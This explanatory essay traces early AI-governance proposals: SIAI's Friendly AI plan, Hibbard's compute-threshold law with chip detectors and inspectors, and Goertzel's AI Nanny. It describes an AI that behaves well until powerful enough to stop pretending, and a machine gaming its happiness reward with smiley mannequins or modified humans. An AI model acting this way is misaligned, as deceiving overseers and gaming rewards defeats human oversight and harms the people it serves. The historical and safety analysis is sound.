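# Early proposals for governing advanced AI, before 2014

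## What did AI-risk groups plan before 2014, and who proposed something else?

Before 2014, a small number of people worried that machines might one day become far more intelligent than humans and escape human control. The groups founded to study that danger mostly hoped for a technical solution, in which careful researchers would work out how to make such a machine safe and somebody would build a safe one before anyone built an unsafe one. Other people in computer science, law and ethics wanted institutions to manage the danger. Their proposals included government regulation of designs, liability law, review boards for research, codes of ethics, weapons treaties, and a machine that would police other machines.

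Two organizations were central to the technical camp. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit founded in 2000, worked on safe superintelligence and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University studied threats to humanity's survival more broadly. FHI did research and had no plan to build anything. In a 2013 conversation (transcript in MIRI 2014), Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, counted FHI among the groups that had taken over strategy research and similar work from MIRI. The outlook of these organizations was "mainstream" only within a very small field. As late as 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, SIAI's best-known theorist, saw almost nobody in academia attempting the research he thought necessary.

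### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most kinds of thinking, unlike a chess program, which does one thing well. A superintelligence would be far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The idea predates the AI-risk groups. In *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*, a paper that helped found the subject, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1966) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion".

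In a *hard takeoff*, AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within days or months. In a *soft takeoff*, this takes years or decades. Much of the dispute over institutions depends on how fast the rise would be, because parliaments, regulators and treaty conferences take years to act.

*Friendly AI* was SIAI's name for a superintelligence whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way even after it has rewritten its own code many times.

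### The build-it-first plan

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) briefly set out the institute's reasoning in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They worried that a superintelligence indifferent to humans could use the scarce energy and matter we need to survive for other goals, and they dismissed the robot rebellion of science fiction. They added that testing might not catch the problem, since an unsafe AI might behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

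They then argued that the explosion might be sudden, though they granted that returns could diminish as an AI used up the easy improvements. If software was the bottleneck, as most of the field believed, cheap hardware would keep accumulating, and whoever finally wrote the software could run many fast copies at once. Humans, as the first species able to produce a technological civilization, might also be close to the least intelligent species that could. An AI with humanlike research ability might therefore reach superintelligence before researchers and policymakers had adequate safety measures in place.

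The paper mentioned the suggestion by Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, that the world should regulate and restrict such technologies. It replied in three sentences that well-designed AI could bring enormous benefits, and that these benefits and the competitive advantage from AI would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. The institute's "primary approach" was therefore to promote Friendly AI.

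In their technical program, Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for strong guarantees about what an AI was trying to do, even though nobody could guarantee the result. An engineer can similarly inspect a chess program and see that it searches for winning positions, without being able to prove that it will beat a grandmaster. The guarantee would have to survive perhaps a million changes that the AI made to its own code. They drew on a thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. An AI that started with good goals, and could foresee what its changes would do, should protect those goals for the same reason. Choosing the goals was the hard part, because human values are too complicated to write down as a list of commands. The AI might have to learn them by observing and questioning people, and then aim at what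 those people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

This does not specify who would build the AI, and the paper discussed promoting Friendly AI and "seeding" research that the institute was too small to carry out alone.

### The conversation of October 2013

On October 27, 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three skeptics of their strategy: Holden Karnofsky, co-CEO of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoc in biophysics there. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements. MIRI edited and paraphrased the full 62-page transcript, so its wording is only roughly what people said.

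Karnofsky first asked what MIRI was working on and why. Yudkowsky replied that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it." In practice this meant finding people who could map the theoretical problems, raising money to pay them, and holding research workshops. He added that the AI did not have to come out of "MIRI's basement", but it did have to come from a project that had been far more worried about safety, from the start, than any AI project he could see.

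That last condition explains much of the plan. Yudkowsky had little hope that results handed to a random AGI project thirty years later would make its machine safe. Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software, where engineers who need guarantees choose a different architecture from those who only need the software to work. Yudkowsky estimated that specifying how the AI should arrive at its goals was about 10 percent of the job. The other 90 percent was building the rest of the AI so rigorously that the goals kept working as the AI improved itself.

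If most of the work on Friendly AI is also work on AI, publishing it helps careless builders too. Muehlhauser thought one of the real disagreements was whether researchers could tackle most of the problem in public or needed to keep some of it secret.

Karnofsky thought the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and a hand-picked team. He thought it needed to become an academic field, like string theory, and that much of it would be easier to solve later, with better AI tools. Muehlhauser conceded that people often asked how a non-profit team could possibly build Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI, and he called the objection "quite a reasonable one". Yudkowsky said that he did not really think in those terms; he looked at the problem and tried to pull resources toward it. This barely addressed feasibility. He gave a better answer when Karnofsky pressed the idea of an open field,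 saying he would find it far more attractive if he could picture a world in which everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known how to build an AGI five years earlier.

Institutions came up only in passing. Karnofsky pointed out that people had sometimes recognized a technology as dangerous and agreed to hold back until they were ready, often with governments taking control of it. Yudkowsky moved on to another point, but later brought up the physicist Leo Szilard, whose campaign over nuclear chain reactions ended with a letter from Einstein that President Roosevelt took seriously. Yudkowsky doubted that a president would respond that way now. He ranked dangers by how easily governments could understand them, from easiest to hardest: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and Friendly AI. He thought governments stopped understanding somewhere between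 the viruses and the nanotechnology, and that AI was "just beyond them".

Karnofsky and Amodei disagreed strongly with Yudkowsky. In MIRI's summary of the dispute, they held that people rally to safety issues fairly easily, which Yudkowsky denied. Karnofsky said it is not that hard to get powerful people's support by telling them that a technology has military implications. Amodei believed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Neither side had much evidence. Karnofsky called his view a hypothesis and suggested that someone look at how earlier dangerous technologies had played out. MIRI later moved toward policy, and readers of its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* asked how confident it was that a research organization could make a difference there.

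Two remarks in the transcript show that the technical plan depended closely on pessimism about institutions. Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic about civilization's chances if he expected a series of AI disasters of gradually increasing size, which people could plot on a chart, but he expected no such warning. When he guessed that an AI that answered questions without goals of its own would take fifty years longer to develop than a Friendly AI, Muehlhauser observed that many slower and safer approaches would open up if one could persuade the whole world to stop building AI in the meantime. Nobody in the room proposed working on that, and even the skeptics mainly wanted MIRI to recruit academics.

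### Other answers, and where they fit

Calls for some kind of institution go back further than SIAI. A timeline by lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (the name is Muehlhauser's online handle), starts with the English writer Samuel Butler, who in 1863 urged people to destroy every machine. This was a call for relinquishment, the choice not to develop a technology because it is too dangerous. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, made the milder proposal of an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He had opened an earlier paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he evidently saw no conflict between the two positions.

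The most useful map of the later proposals comes from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In May 2003 he was arguing with SIAI's supporters on SL4, a mailing list about the prospect of superintelligence. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, divided public policy toward AI into three options:

1. Prohibit it, as Joy had advocated in *Wired* magazine in 2000.
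2. Allow it without regulation, the position he attributed to SIAI and most members of the list.
3. Allow it and regulate it, his own position.

He thought prohibition was technically impossible and politically unlikely. He thought leaving AI alone was politically impossible, because frightened voters would demand action once machines began to surprise them, and almost certainly unsafe. He therefore defended regulation as the best of a bad set of alternatives, and wanted to direct it at the values that designers build into their machines.

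Hibbard was replying in part to Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had suggested that the quarrel was really about how fast AI would develop. Goertzel wrote that government regulation and careful peer review might matter if true AI arrived gradually, but that much of what SIAI was saying applied better to a hard takeoff. He guessed that the takeoff would be "semi-hard," which he did not find very reassuring. Hibbard accepted that timing was crucial. He expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away, and a rapid rise to very high intelligence to come years or decades after that. He conceded that if the change came too fast for the public and the government to react, regulation would arrive too late to matter.

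His description of SIAI needs correcting, at least for the institute's later years. By 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues were listing four research programs worth starting: Friendly AI, brain emulation, models of AI risk, and "institutional improvements". The last covered better forecasting, ways of pooling expert opinion, and methods of international cooperation that might prevent an arms race won by whoever took the fewest safety precautions. They doubted that a restrictive treaty could work, but that is a weaker position than holding that governments should keep out.

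Several of the later proposals appear in *Regulation and AI Risk*, a short survey on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people worried about AI. Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong argued in 2009 that AGI would be so destabilizing that world leaders might cooperate more than usual. John McGinnis, a law professor, wanted governments to fund safe AGI but not regulate AGI at all. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed boards to vet AGI research, modeled on those that already oversee university research in medicine and the social sciences.

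| Proposer | Year | Instrument | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 2000 | Prohibition or worldwide restriction | Governments acting together |
| Hibbard | 2003 | Regulation of the values built into AI | Government regulators |
| Shulman and Armstrong | 2009 | Cooperation between states | The states themselves |
| McGinnis | 2010 | Public funding for safe AGI | Nobody; the government pays and does not regulate |
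| Yampolskiy and Fox | 2012 | Review of proposed AGI research | Review boards |

The right-hand column gives little detail. Several advocates of regulation were criticized on LessWrong for being vague about the details, and "governments acting together" expresses a hope more than it identifies who would enforce the rules.

Some proposals also don't fit neatly into Hibbard's three options. McGinnis wanted the state to leave AI unregulated but fund safe AI. Goertzel later proposed making an AI the enforcer. His "AI Nanny", a machine slightly above human level, would watch the world and delay the creation of anything stronger. Hugo de Garis, who coined "artilect" for a machine vastly more intelligent than humans, wanted a worldwide political decision on whether to build such machines at all, a question that comes before how to regulate them.

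These people were not all outsiders to the same degree. Hibbard and Goertzel argued their case on a mailing list full of SIAI's supporters. Shulman had been a visiting fellow at the institute and co-wrote the 2010 paper that made Friendly AI its primary approach.

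## How would Bill Hibbard have regulated superintelligent machines?

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued for regulation partly because he expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by corporations and governments, while researchers had five-thousand-dollar machines on their desks. He thought the owners would choose what the AIs valued, so corporations would make them pursue profit and governments would make them pursue political and military power.

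Hibbard quoted SIAI's prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and its view that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest people, who were the most likely to get Friendliness right. He replied that researchers would lose control of their discoveries by publishing them, selling them, or making them while working for a wealthy organization. A government could also seize the work and forbid publication, as he said had happened to cryptography research in the 1970s.

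Hibbard worried most about a machine that could hold conversations and close relationships with billions of people at once, which he described in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column in a computer graphics journal. Humans manage about 200 good acquaintances, he noted in a later essay, and a machine without that limit could predict and manipulate both markets and politics, so it mattered a great deal whom the machine served.

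Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement, acting through elected government, could force these organizations to protect everyone's interests. The movement would resemble the consumer and environmental movements, and the government would need an agency to monitor AI development. In 2001 he had compared the rules he wanted to safety rules for cars and household chemicals, which people like because such rules make the products serve them better.

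Hibbard's argument is awkward because he counted governments among the institutions that would give AIs dangerous values, yet asked government to prevent it. He relied on voters to resolve this conflict, which explains why he spent so much of his later writing on public education and so little on regulators. Yudkowsky (2003) rejected Hibbard's whole view and, in a reply to the critique on the same mailing list, listed six disagreements with his model of AI. He thought people would destroy the world by accident, so a fight over whose values the machine got was a fight over "who gets to commit suicide".

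### The rule

Yudkowsky then issued a challenge that, he said, had defeated every advocate of AI regulation so far. He asked Hibbard to name one specific regulation, in enforceable detail, that would make a safe singularity more likely if a government tried to enforce it. ("Singularity" here means the start of Good's intelligence explosion.)

Hibbard answered on May 29 in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003). He proposed a law under which any machine that could learn and perform at least N mathematical operations per second would be allowed only one initial reinforcement value, human happiness. He admitted that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement, and that professionals would have to refine his ideas.

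A reinforcement value is what a learning machine is rewarded for. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that brought more of it. Hibbard's machines would receive rewards for making people happy, much as a game-playing program might receive them for winning.

Engineers would build a separate detector to measure happiness. Experts in human behavior would train it through supervised learning, using examples until it could recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language. The machine's reward would come from the detector's output. Hibbard expected an intelligent machine to build a much richer set of values on top of this simple initial one, as a baby does.

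Hibbard guessed that N should be 10^15, or a million billion, which he wanted to be high enough to leave ordinary heavy computing alone and low enough to cover anything much more intelligent than a human. The rules would not cover most weather models at any speed, because those models do not learn. Hibbard defined learning as a change over time in how a system responds to its inputs. Anyone with a harmless learning program that needed more than N could apply for an exemption, and inspectors would check how they used the program. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

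Hibbard expected machine intelligence to appear first in a facility like the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer that ran at 4x10^13 operations per second. The rule's threshold, N, was 25 times that speed, so the rule would not have applied to anyone in 2003. Hibbard was content with that, having written three days before the draft that regulation would be counterproductive while nothing in AI research approached real intelligence.

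A single chip can now exceed Hibbard's limit, N. Nvidia's B200, a chip for AI data centers, performs about 2x10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, which is twice N. In the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use for physical simulations, it performs about 4x10^13, roughly the speed of the Earth Simulator supercomputer. Hibbard did not specify which kind of arithmetic he meant. A statute would have to, because the chip's speed differs about fiftyfold between the two.

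N is a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a legal duty applies. It measures how fast a machine runs, whereas the best-known threshold in force today, in the European Union's AI Act, counts the total operations used to train a model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once that total exceeds 10^25. A machine running at exactly N would need 10^25 / 10^15 = 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to perform that many operations. Ten thousand such machines working together at full speed would need less than twelve days.

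A developer could escape Hibbard's rule by using a slower machine for longer, but this would not work under the EU AI Act. Hibbard also wanted the law to specify what the machine should value. The Act leaves that open, but requires developers above its threshold to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model.

Under Hibbard's definition of learning, his rule would cover the training of a language model but arguably not the finished model that people use. Developers usually freeze a model's internal numbers when training ends, so its response to a given input no longer changes with experience. Hibbard had little reason to consider this difficulty in 2003.

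### Two ways to enforce it

Hibbard called enforcement a hard problem. His one consolation was that it would only have to work until the singularity, after which the job would pass to AIs he hoped would be safe.

In his strict version, only the government could develop learning machines above N, apart from the harmless ones he exempted. He compared this to the Manhattan Project. Private contractors could take part, and several designs could compete inside the project. The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee a review of every design. He also expected the project's enormous budget to draw talented designers away from illegal projects.

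The milder version kept the government project but also allowed licensed private projects. Inspectors would work inside the private design teams. The designers would carry the burden of proof, so an inspector could reject a design for being impossible to understand. The Academies would oversee the review of these designs too.

Both versions depend on finding people who break the rule, and Hibbard proposed looking for their computers and their staff. Computing chips are everywhere, but few factories can make them, so manufacturers could build a detector into every chip above a certain power. When many such chips worked together on one tightly connected problem, the detectors would detect this and the chips would stop, unless the owner had an inspection certificate. Hibbard took the idea from TCPA, although he opposed TCPA itself, which was an industry scheme to put copyright protection into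 chips. He also suggested banning open sales of the most powerful chips, so that only certified and inspected computing centers could buy them.

Hibbard set the chip limit at N divided by M, where M is 1,000 or 10,000. He did not explain his reasoning, but if every unmonitored chip is slower than N/M, anyone who wants to reach N without monitored chips needs more than M of them. A larger M therefore means that any illegal cluster the detectors miss must contain more chips, which makes it easier to notice by other means.

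A larger M also lowers the limit on each chip. With M at 1,000, the limit is 10^12 operations per second, which Hibbard thought would be plenty for home graphics and sound. With M at 10,000, the limit falls to 10^11, and a 10^12 chip becomes illegal to sell openly. He admitted that the controls would somewhat distort the computing world. Recent smartphones exceed even the looser limit.

Hibbard relied on ordinary police work to find the people involved. An ambitious AI project needs many experts, and some of them will take bribes or fall out with one another and inform on the rest. Police work would fail if the police were corrupt or lazy, so he wanted an aggressive public movement to keep pressure on them.

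Hibbard also proposed international treaties like those that control certain weapons. They would prohibit the military use of learning machines above N and create bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, to coordinate regulation and inspection. Under the strict version, the American government could therefore build these machines but its armed forces could not use them, and Hibbard did not discuss how long a government would accept that restriction.

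He did list three "wild cards" that could upset the plan:

- A new technology, such as quantum computing, lets anyone with $100 million build devices that perform 10^30 operations per second.
- Novamente, Goertzel's AI project, reaches human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second.
- Saddam Hussein buys a million PlayStation 2 consoles, hires AI designers and builds an unsafe machine in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

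The scheme would fail in the Novamente case. If 10^11 operations per second were enough, one home chip of the kind Hibbard considered harmless would be ten times faster than necessary, and no regulator could inspect every home. The joke about Saddam Hussein shows a smaller flaw. Each console's main processor managed about 6x10^9 operations per second, far too few to need a detector under either value of M, but a million of them would together reach about six times N. Only informers, or someone investigating a million missing consoles, could have caught him. Hibbard conceded that no plan could meet every contingency and that strategy would have to adapt.

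Hibbard's proposal answers Yudkowsky's challenge better than its reputation for vagueness suggests. It contains a number, a trigger, two kinds of institution and a way to look for cheats. Its main weakness is that an inspector would have to decide whether happiness really was a machine's only initial value, which is harder than counting operations.

### The objections he expected

In his post of May 26, Hibbard had already worked through the objections that members of the list were raising.

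Hibbard dismissed the claim that government employees were too stupid to understand advanced designs as an ignorant prejudice. He pointed to the scientists of the Manhattan Project and to those in government who were finding cures for diseases. He also argued that designers would have to satisfy regulators that a design was safe, as they do with other dangerous technologies. If some brilliant designers refused to cooperate, he argued, others just as brilliant would agree to.

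Others feared that regulation would slow down the honest projects and let a secret, reckless one finish first. Hibbard answered that secrecy is expensive too, because a secret project must hide its computers, staff and network connections. He also expected a frightened public to pay for an enormous federal project. To show how much money was available, he cited an American economy of about $10 trillion a year, a federal budget of $2.3 trillion and a defense budget of $0.4 trillion.

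This reply works best if dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware and a large staff, and badly if one insight lets a small group build it with little of either. Believers in a hard takeoff feared the second case, and his own Novamente example describes it.

Hibbard was less sure about countries that refused to regulate, which he called "a disturbing problem". He hoped that non-democracies would continue to disappear, that democracies would learn to work together, and that their greater wealth would let them build a safe machine first. He did not mention treaties until the draft three days later. Neither post explains how inspectors would get into a country that did not want them.

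Hibbard granted that a secret project could use AI to attack the world with self-replicating nanotechnology, the scenario known as "grey goo". But he put the chance that AI would be unsafe without regulation close to 1.0, and thought that regulation would add much less than that to the chance of such an attack. He offered no calculation for either estimate. A reader who puts the danger of unregulated AI at, say, 20 percent would find the comparison much less one-sided.

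Several people pointed out that regulators could not follow an AI's thoughts, and that the AI would go on to design others that nobody understood. Hibbard agreed that nobody could predict an AI's detailed thoughts, but he believed one could predict that it would try to satisfy its reinforcement values, so he wanted regulators to inspect those values. Once the first AIs were safe, he thought, humans could trust them to design more intelligent ones and to check one another's designs. In a passage that Schoon (2003) quoted on the mailing list, Hibbard explained that he had similarly proposed in his book *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002) that the people who taught young AIs should undergo public monitoring and the same screening as people who control major weapons.

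The last objection was that some AI designs have no reinforcement value, so the wording of his rule left it unclear what the law would require of them. Hibbard replied that all intelligence is fundamentally reinforcement learning, even when the design does not look like it. If he was wrong, his law would have either meant nothing for those designs or banned them.

### The happiness detector

Yudkowsky answered the draft on the day it appeared. He complained that Congress could not understand how little it knew, and he thought Hibbard's draft had just demonstrated the danger (Yudkowsky, 2003). His technical objection, which Hibbard (2003) quoted in his reply the next day, was that a machine with this reward could satisfy its detector without making anyone happy. It could give people a drug that produced euphoria, or replace them with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" that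 displayed all the right expressions. The machine would seem to work well until it was strong enough to do either.

Hibbard thought the example described a stupid machine, and that an intelligent one would use a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions. That model would associate happiness with family, food, freedom and meaningful work. He compared the intelligent machine to a baby, whose simple liking for warmth and milk grows into a rich attachment to its mother. He also said that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

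This argument is charming, but it assumes its conclusion. Hibbard is attached to his wife herself, and the sound of her voice is evidence of how she feels. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a machine would also come to care about the person or only about the signal from its detector.

Two years later, in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) gave a different answer to critics who expected a galaxy of smiling dolls. He wrote that they were assuming humans could recognize people and their happiness more accurately than a superintelligent machine could, which he found absurd. The machine would also keep relearning what people and happiness look like, so its detector would never become fixed.

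Hibbard also revised the reward so that the machine would aim at long-term life satisfaction and give little weight to immediate pleasure, which would deal with the euphoria drug. It should concentrate on the least happy people, and go on counting each dead person as maximally unhappy so that it has no incentive to kill the miserable. His earlier rule had fixed the machine's values in one sentence, but he now wrote that a political process must ultimately settle them, because these choices involve politics as well as engineering.

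The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that used Hibbard's 2001 column as an example of technical failure. The chapter retold a story, possibly apocryphal, about army researchers who trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, which instead learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Hibbard protested that a superintelligence would hardly make such an elementary mistake.

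Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake if given the same photographs. The network was stupid only compared with what its programmers intended, which nobody had given it access to.

He set out the problem more fully in a second reply (Yudkowsky, 2006). In his example, a machine is trained on pictures of human smiles, which count as happy, and of dogs, cats, boats and a car, which do not. After becoming superintelligent, it sees tiny artificial smiley faces for the first time. It can easily tell them apart from human faces, but it must also decide whether they belong with the human smiles or with the dogs and boats, and the training examples are equally consistent with either. Neither the picture nor greater intelligence supplies the correct answer, which has to come from the way the machine was already inclined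 to sort things.

Yudkowsky thought further training would not fix the machine either. Early on, it could not make molecular smileys, so its designers would have no chance to correct it for making them. Once it could, their frowns would count for very little against trillions of artificial smiles.

Hibbard (2006), writing between those two replies, dropped the part of his 2001 proposal in which engineers would hard-wire the recognition of humans and their emotions. He now preferred a system with two layers. One would keep learning to recognize happiness, guided by whether people agreed with its judgments, and the other would learn how to produce it. He kept human happiness as the basic value and asked Yudkowsky to attack this stronger version. Yudkowsky thought it had the same flaw, now in how the machine recognized agreement, because a machine rewarded when humans agree with it could manufacture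 tiny loudspeakers that chirp their approval.

Hibbard published his side of the dispute in *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006). He accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to truth, and of assuming that a machine could be intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to recognize a face. Yudkowsky later presented the dispute to a wider audience in the essay *Magical Categories*.

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on this point. Hibbard kept defending the machine's ability to tell a smiley from a person, which Yudkowsky had already granted. Yudkowsky gave a good reason to think that training examples alone cannot rule out the failure, but he did not show how likely the failure was for any particular design.

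The dispute matters for regulation because Hibbard had written one technical solution into his proposed law. If the reward it prescribed were bad, every project that obeyed the law would go wrong in the same way, not just one researcher's project, and the police would arrest anyone who tried another. Yudkowsky remarked in 2003 that he would prohibit Hibbard's architecture if he were inclined to pass regulations. Hibbard replied that banning reinforcement learning would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence.

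### What he changed his mind about

Hibbard and Muehlhauser corresponded about the same problem from April to July 2012. Hibbard argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed, but answered that being able to learn human values does not give a machine the goal of serving them. Hibbard acknowledged that he had no proof of a solution, but he still feared an AI that faithfully served a few rich and powerful people more than one that escaped everyone's control. He also pointed out that even if SIAI solved the technical problem, politics would still be needed to make other builders use the solution.

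Two months after the correspondence ended, Hibbard published a short retraction, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), acknowledging that an AI with his reward would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He maintained that the argument about smiley faces was wrong, and called it moot now that he had admitted the "true error". In both the smiley-face failure and the one he admitted, the machine finds an easier way to earn its reward than giving existing people good lives. The error he admitted is harder to dismiss, because the modified humans really would be satisfied and a perfectly accurate detector would confirm it.

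Hibbard offered a later paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, as the replacement for his old idea. According to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his list of his own writings, the paper won the Singularity Institute's prize for the best AGI safety paper at a conference that December. He also lists becoming a research associate of the institute, by then renamed, the same month. Nine years earlier, he had compared the attitude of the institute's supporters toward the public with that of the Marxists he used to argue with.

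Hibbard's politics changed less than his engineering, although he came to favor openness over control. *Open Source AI* (2008) argues that the designers and managers of superhuman AI act on behalf of all humanity, whether they like it or not. People who act for others are tempted to serve themselves, and the usual protection is to make their decisions public. He therefore wanted AI designs open to anyone who wanted to look for errors. In 2003 he had taken the Manhattan Project as his model, but by 2008 he thought nuclear weapons were a poor analogy for AI, because a small elite could use AI selfishly without wrecking the economy it depended on.

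Openness makes enforcement harder in one respect, because an outlaw who can read the design needs only the hardware. This makes chip controls more important, but Hibbard did not return to them in the 2008 paper. He expected well-intentioned developers, backed by democratic governments with far greater resources, to build superintelligent machines first and have them restrain the bad ones.

Hibbard also asked how SIAI would enforce its own ideas. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006), sent to the organizers of a Stanford event, he asked whether the institute meant to build AI before any other organization and take over the world before governments could react, and, if not, who except a government would make others adopt its design. This was a good question for anyone who planned to build AI first, and he repeated it in the 2008 paper.

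In 2003 Hibbard observed only that a real version of his one-sentence rule would be much longer. By 2015 he still considered regulation inevitable, but was much more worried about how it would be drafted. In *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Muehlhauser for MIRI, he noted that Americans need a license to own automatic weapons or explosives, and thought it would be absurd to license those and leave AI above human level unregulated. He also compared two banking laws, the 37-page Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 and the 848-page Dodd-Frank bill of 2010. He attributed the growth to regulated businesses trying to lighten their burden, and expected AI companies to send large numbers of lawyers, helped by AI systems, to do the same.

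Hibbard again looked to an educated public to insist on its interests, as it had with car safety. He tried to educate the public himself through a petition for transparent AI, a response to a White House inquiry in 2016, and a long series of letters and opinion pieces, which newspapers often declined.

### Inspectors and chip controls today

Some of what Hibbard outlined in 2003 now has a rough counterpart. The resemblance is not evidence that he influenced it, because anyone who wants to control AI through hardware soon notices that few factories make the best chips.

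In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports to China of chips above a set level of performance. These controls apply to foreign buyers, whereas Hibbard also wanted to stop open sales at home. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, is closer to his idea of putting the control inside the chip. It would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, which would help officials find smuggled ones. Hibbard wanted to go further, with chips that would detect what kind of job they were running and stop if the owner had no certificate.

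Companies have also begun to promise inspectors similar to those Hibbard proposed. In September 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Amodei, who was one of the skeptics in the 2013 conversation at MIRI and now heads the AI company Anthropic, committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both commitments are voluntary, whereas the licensed version of Hibbard's plan would have legally barred a private company from building a learning machine above N until the inspectors in its design team were satisfied that it met the government's rule.

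## Could a limited AI hold back more powerful ones?

Hibbard's plan depended on human inspectors and ordinary police. Ben Goertzel, who had taken part in the same mailing-list argument, came to doubt that any human agency could keep up, and proposed using a machine instead. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) described an AI, somewhat more intelligent than people, that would watch the whole world, stop anyone from building something more dangerous, and give up control within 200 years. Goertzel called it an "AI Nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

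Goertzel did not much like his own idea. He wrote that he hated bosses and bureaucracies, that the Nanny irritated him, and that he wanted people to think about building one rather than start building it. He compared it to government, which he likewise found offensive but necessary. Stone Age people had managed without a government because they were few and had no very dangerous technologies.

### Why Goertzel wanted one

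Goertzel feared that AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology would become dangerous well before anyone knew how to create a superintelligence safely. He asked readers to imagine what a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training could do in a couple of decades if they joined forces with terrorists.

Goertzel thought none of the existing plans covered that period. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted "fine-grained relinquishment", which means giving up only the most dangerous technologies. Goertzel doubted that slow-moving regulators could enforce this as destruction became cheaper. Joy wanted to give up much more, but Goertzel expected China and Russia to see an opportunity and carry on if the United States stopped. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would solve the problem, but nobody had any idea how to build it. It seemed to need astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and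 science, while human-level AI might need only a series of moderate ones.

Goertzel summarized his case in five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, people need less intelligence and fewer resources to do more damage.
3. Humans become less and less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is much easier to build than a technology that would very probably bring about a good singularity.
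5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

He called the fifth premise a value judgment and thought the other four were likely but uncertain. The fifth fits awkwardly with a wait of up to 200 years, although he said he had picked that number for convenience.

The argument also needs a premise that he left out, that the world would probably fare better with a Nanny than without one. Even if a Nanny is easier to build than a Friendly AI, people should build one only if that premise is true, and a Nanny that went wrong would already control the world's robots. Goertzel agreed that the real question was whether the world would fare better with a Nanny or without one, but did not estimate the odds on either side.

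### The design

Goertzel listed the Nanny's features with little comment. His answers to critics make the purpose of most of them fairly clear.

| Feature | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Intelligence somewhat above human level | To outwit anyone building a rival, without the uncertainty of a vastly superhuman mind |
| Links to surveillance systems online and in the physical world | To find dangerous projects |
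| Control of robots, robot factories, automated buildings and self-driving cars | To act on what it finds, and to produce goods |
| An explicit set of goals that governs its actions | To let designers choose what it pursues |
| A strong inhibition against changing those goals | To keep it from becoming a dictator |
| A strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence | To prevent it from starting an intelligence explosion itself |
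| A mandate to block technologies that threaten its other goals | To hold back stronger AI and other dangers |
| A mandate to help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity | To make the wait pleasant |
| A strong inhibition against acts that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance | To give humanity something like a veto |
| Openness to thoughtful people who think it has misread its goals | To allow corrections |
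| A mandate to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | To end its rule |

The first feature was intelligence "not too dramatically" above human level, but Goertzel suggested that the machine might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. Humans would probably struggle to supervise such a machine. He needed a large gap, though, for the machine to supervise humans. When critics asked how the Nanny would recognize a technology more intelligent than itself, he told them to picture a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. The person would notice what the chimps were building long before they finished it.

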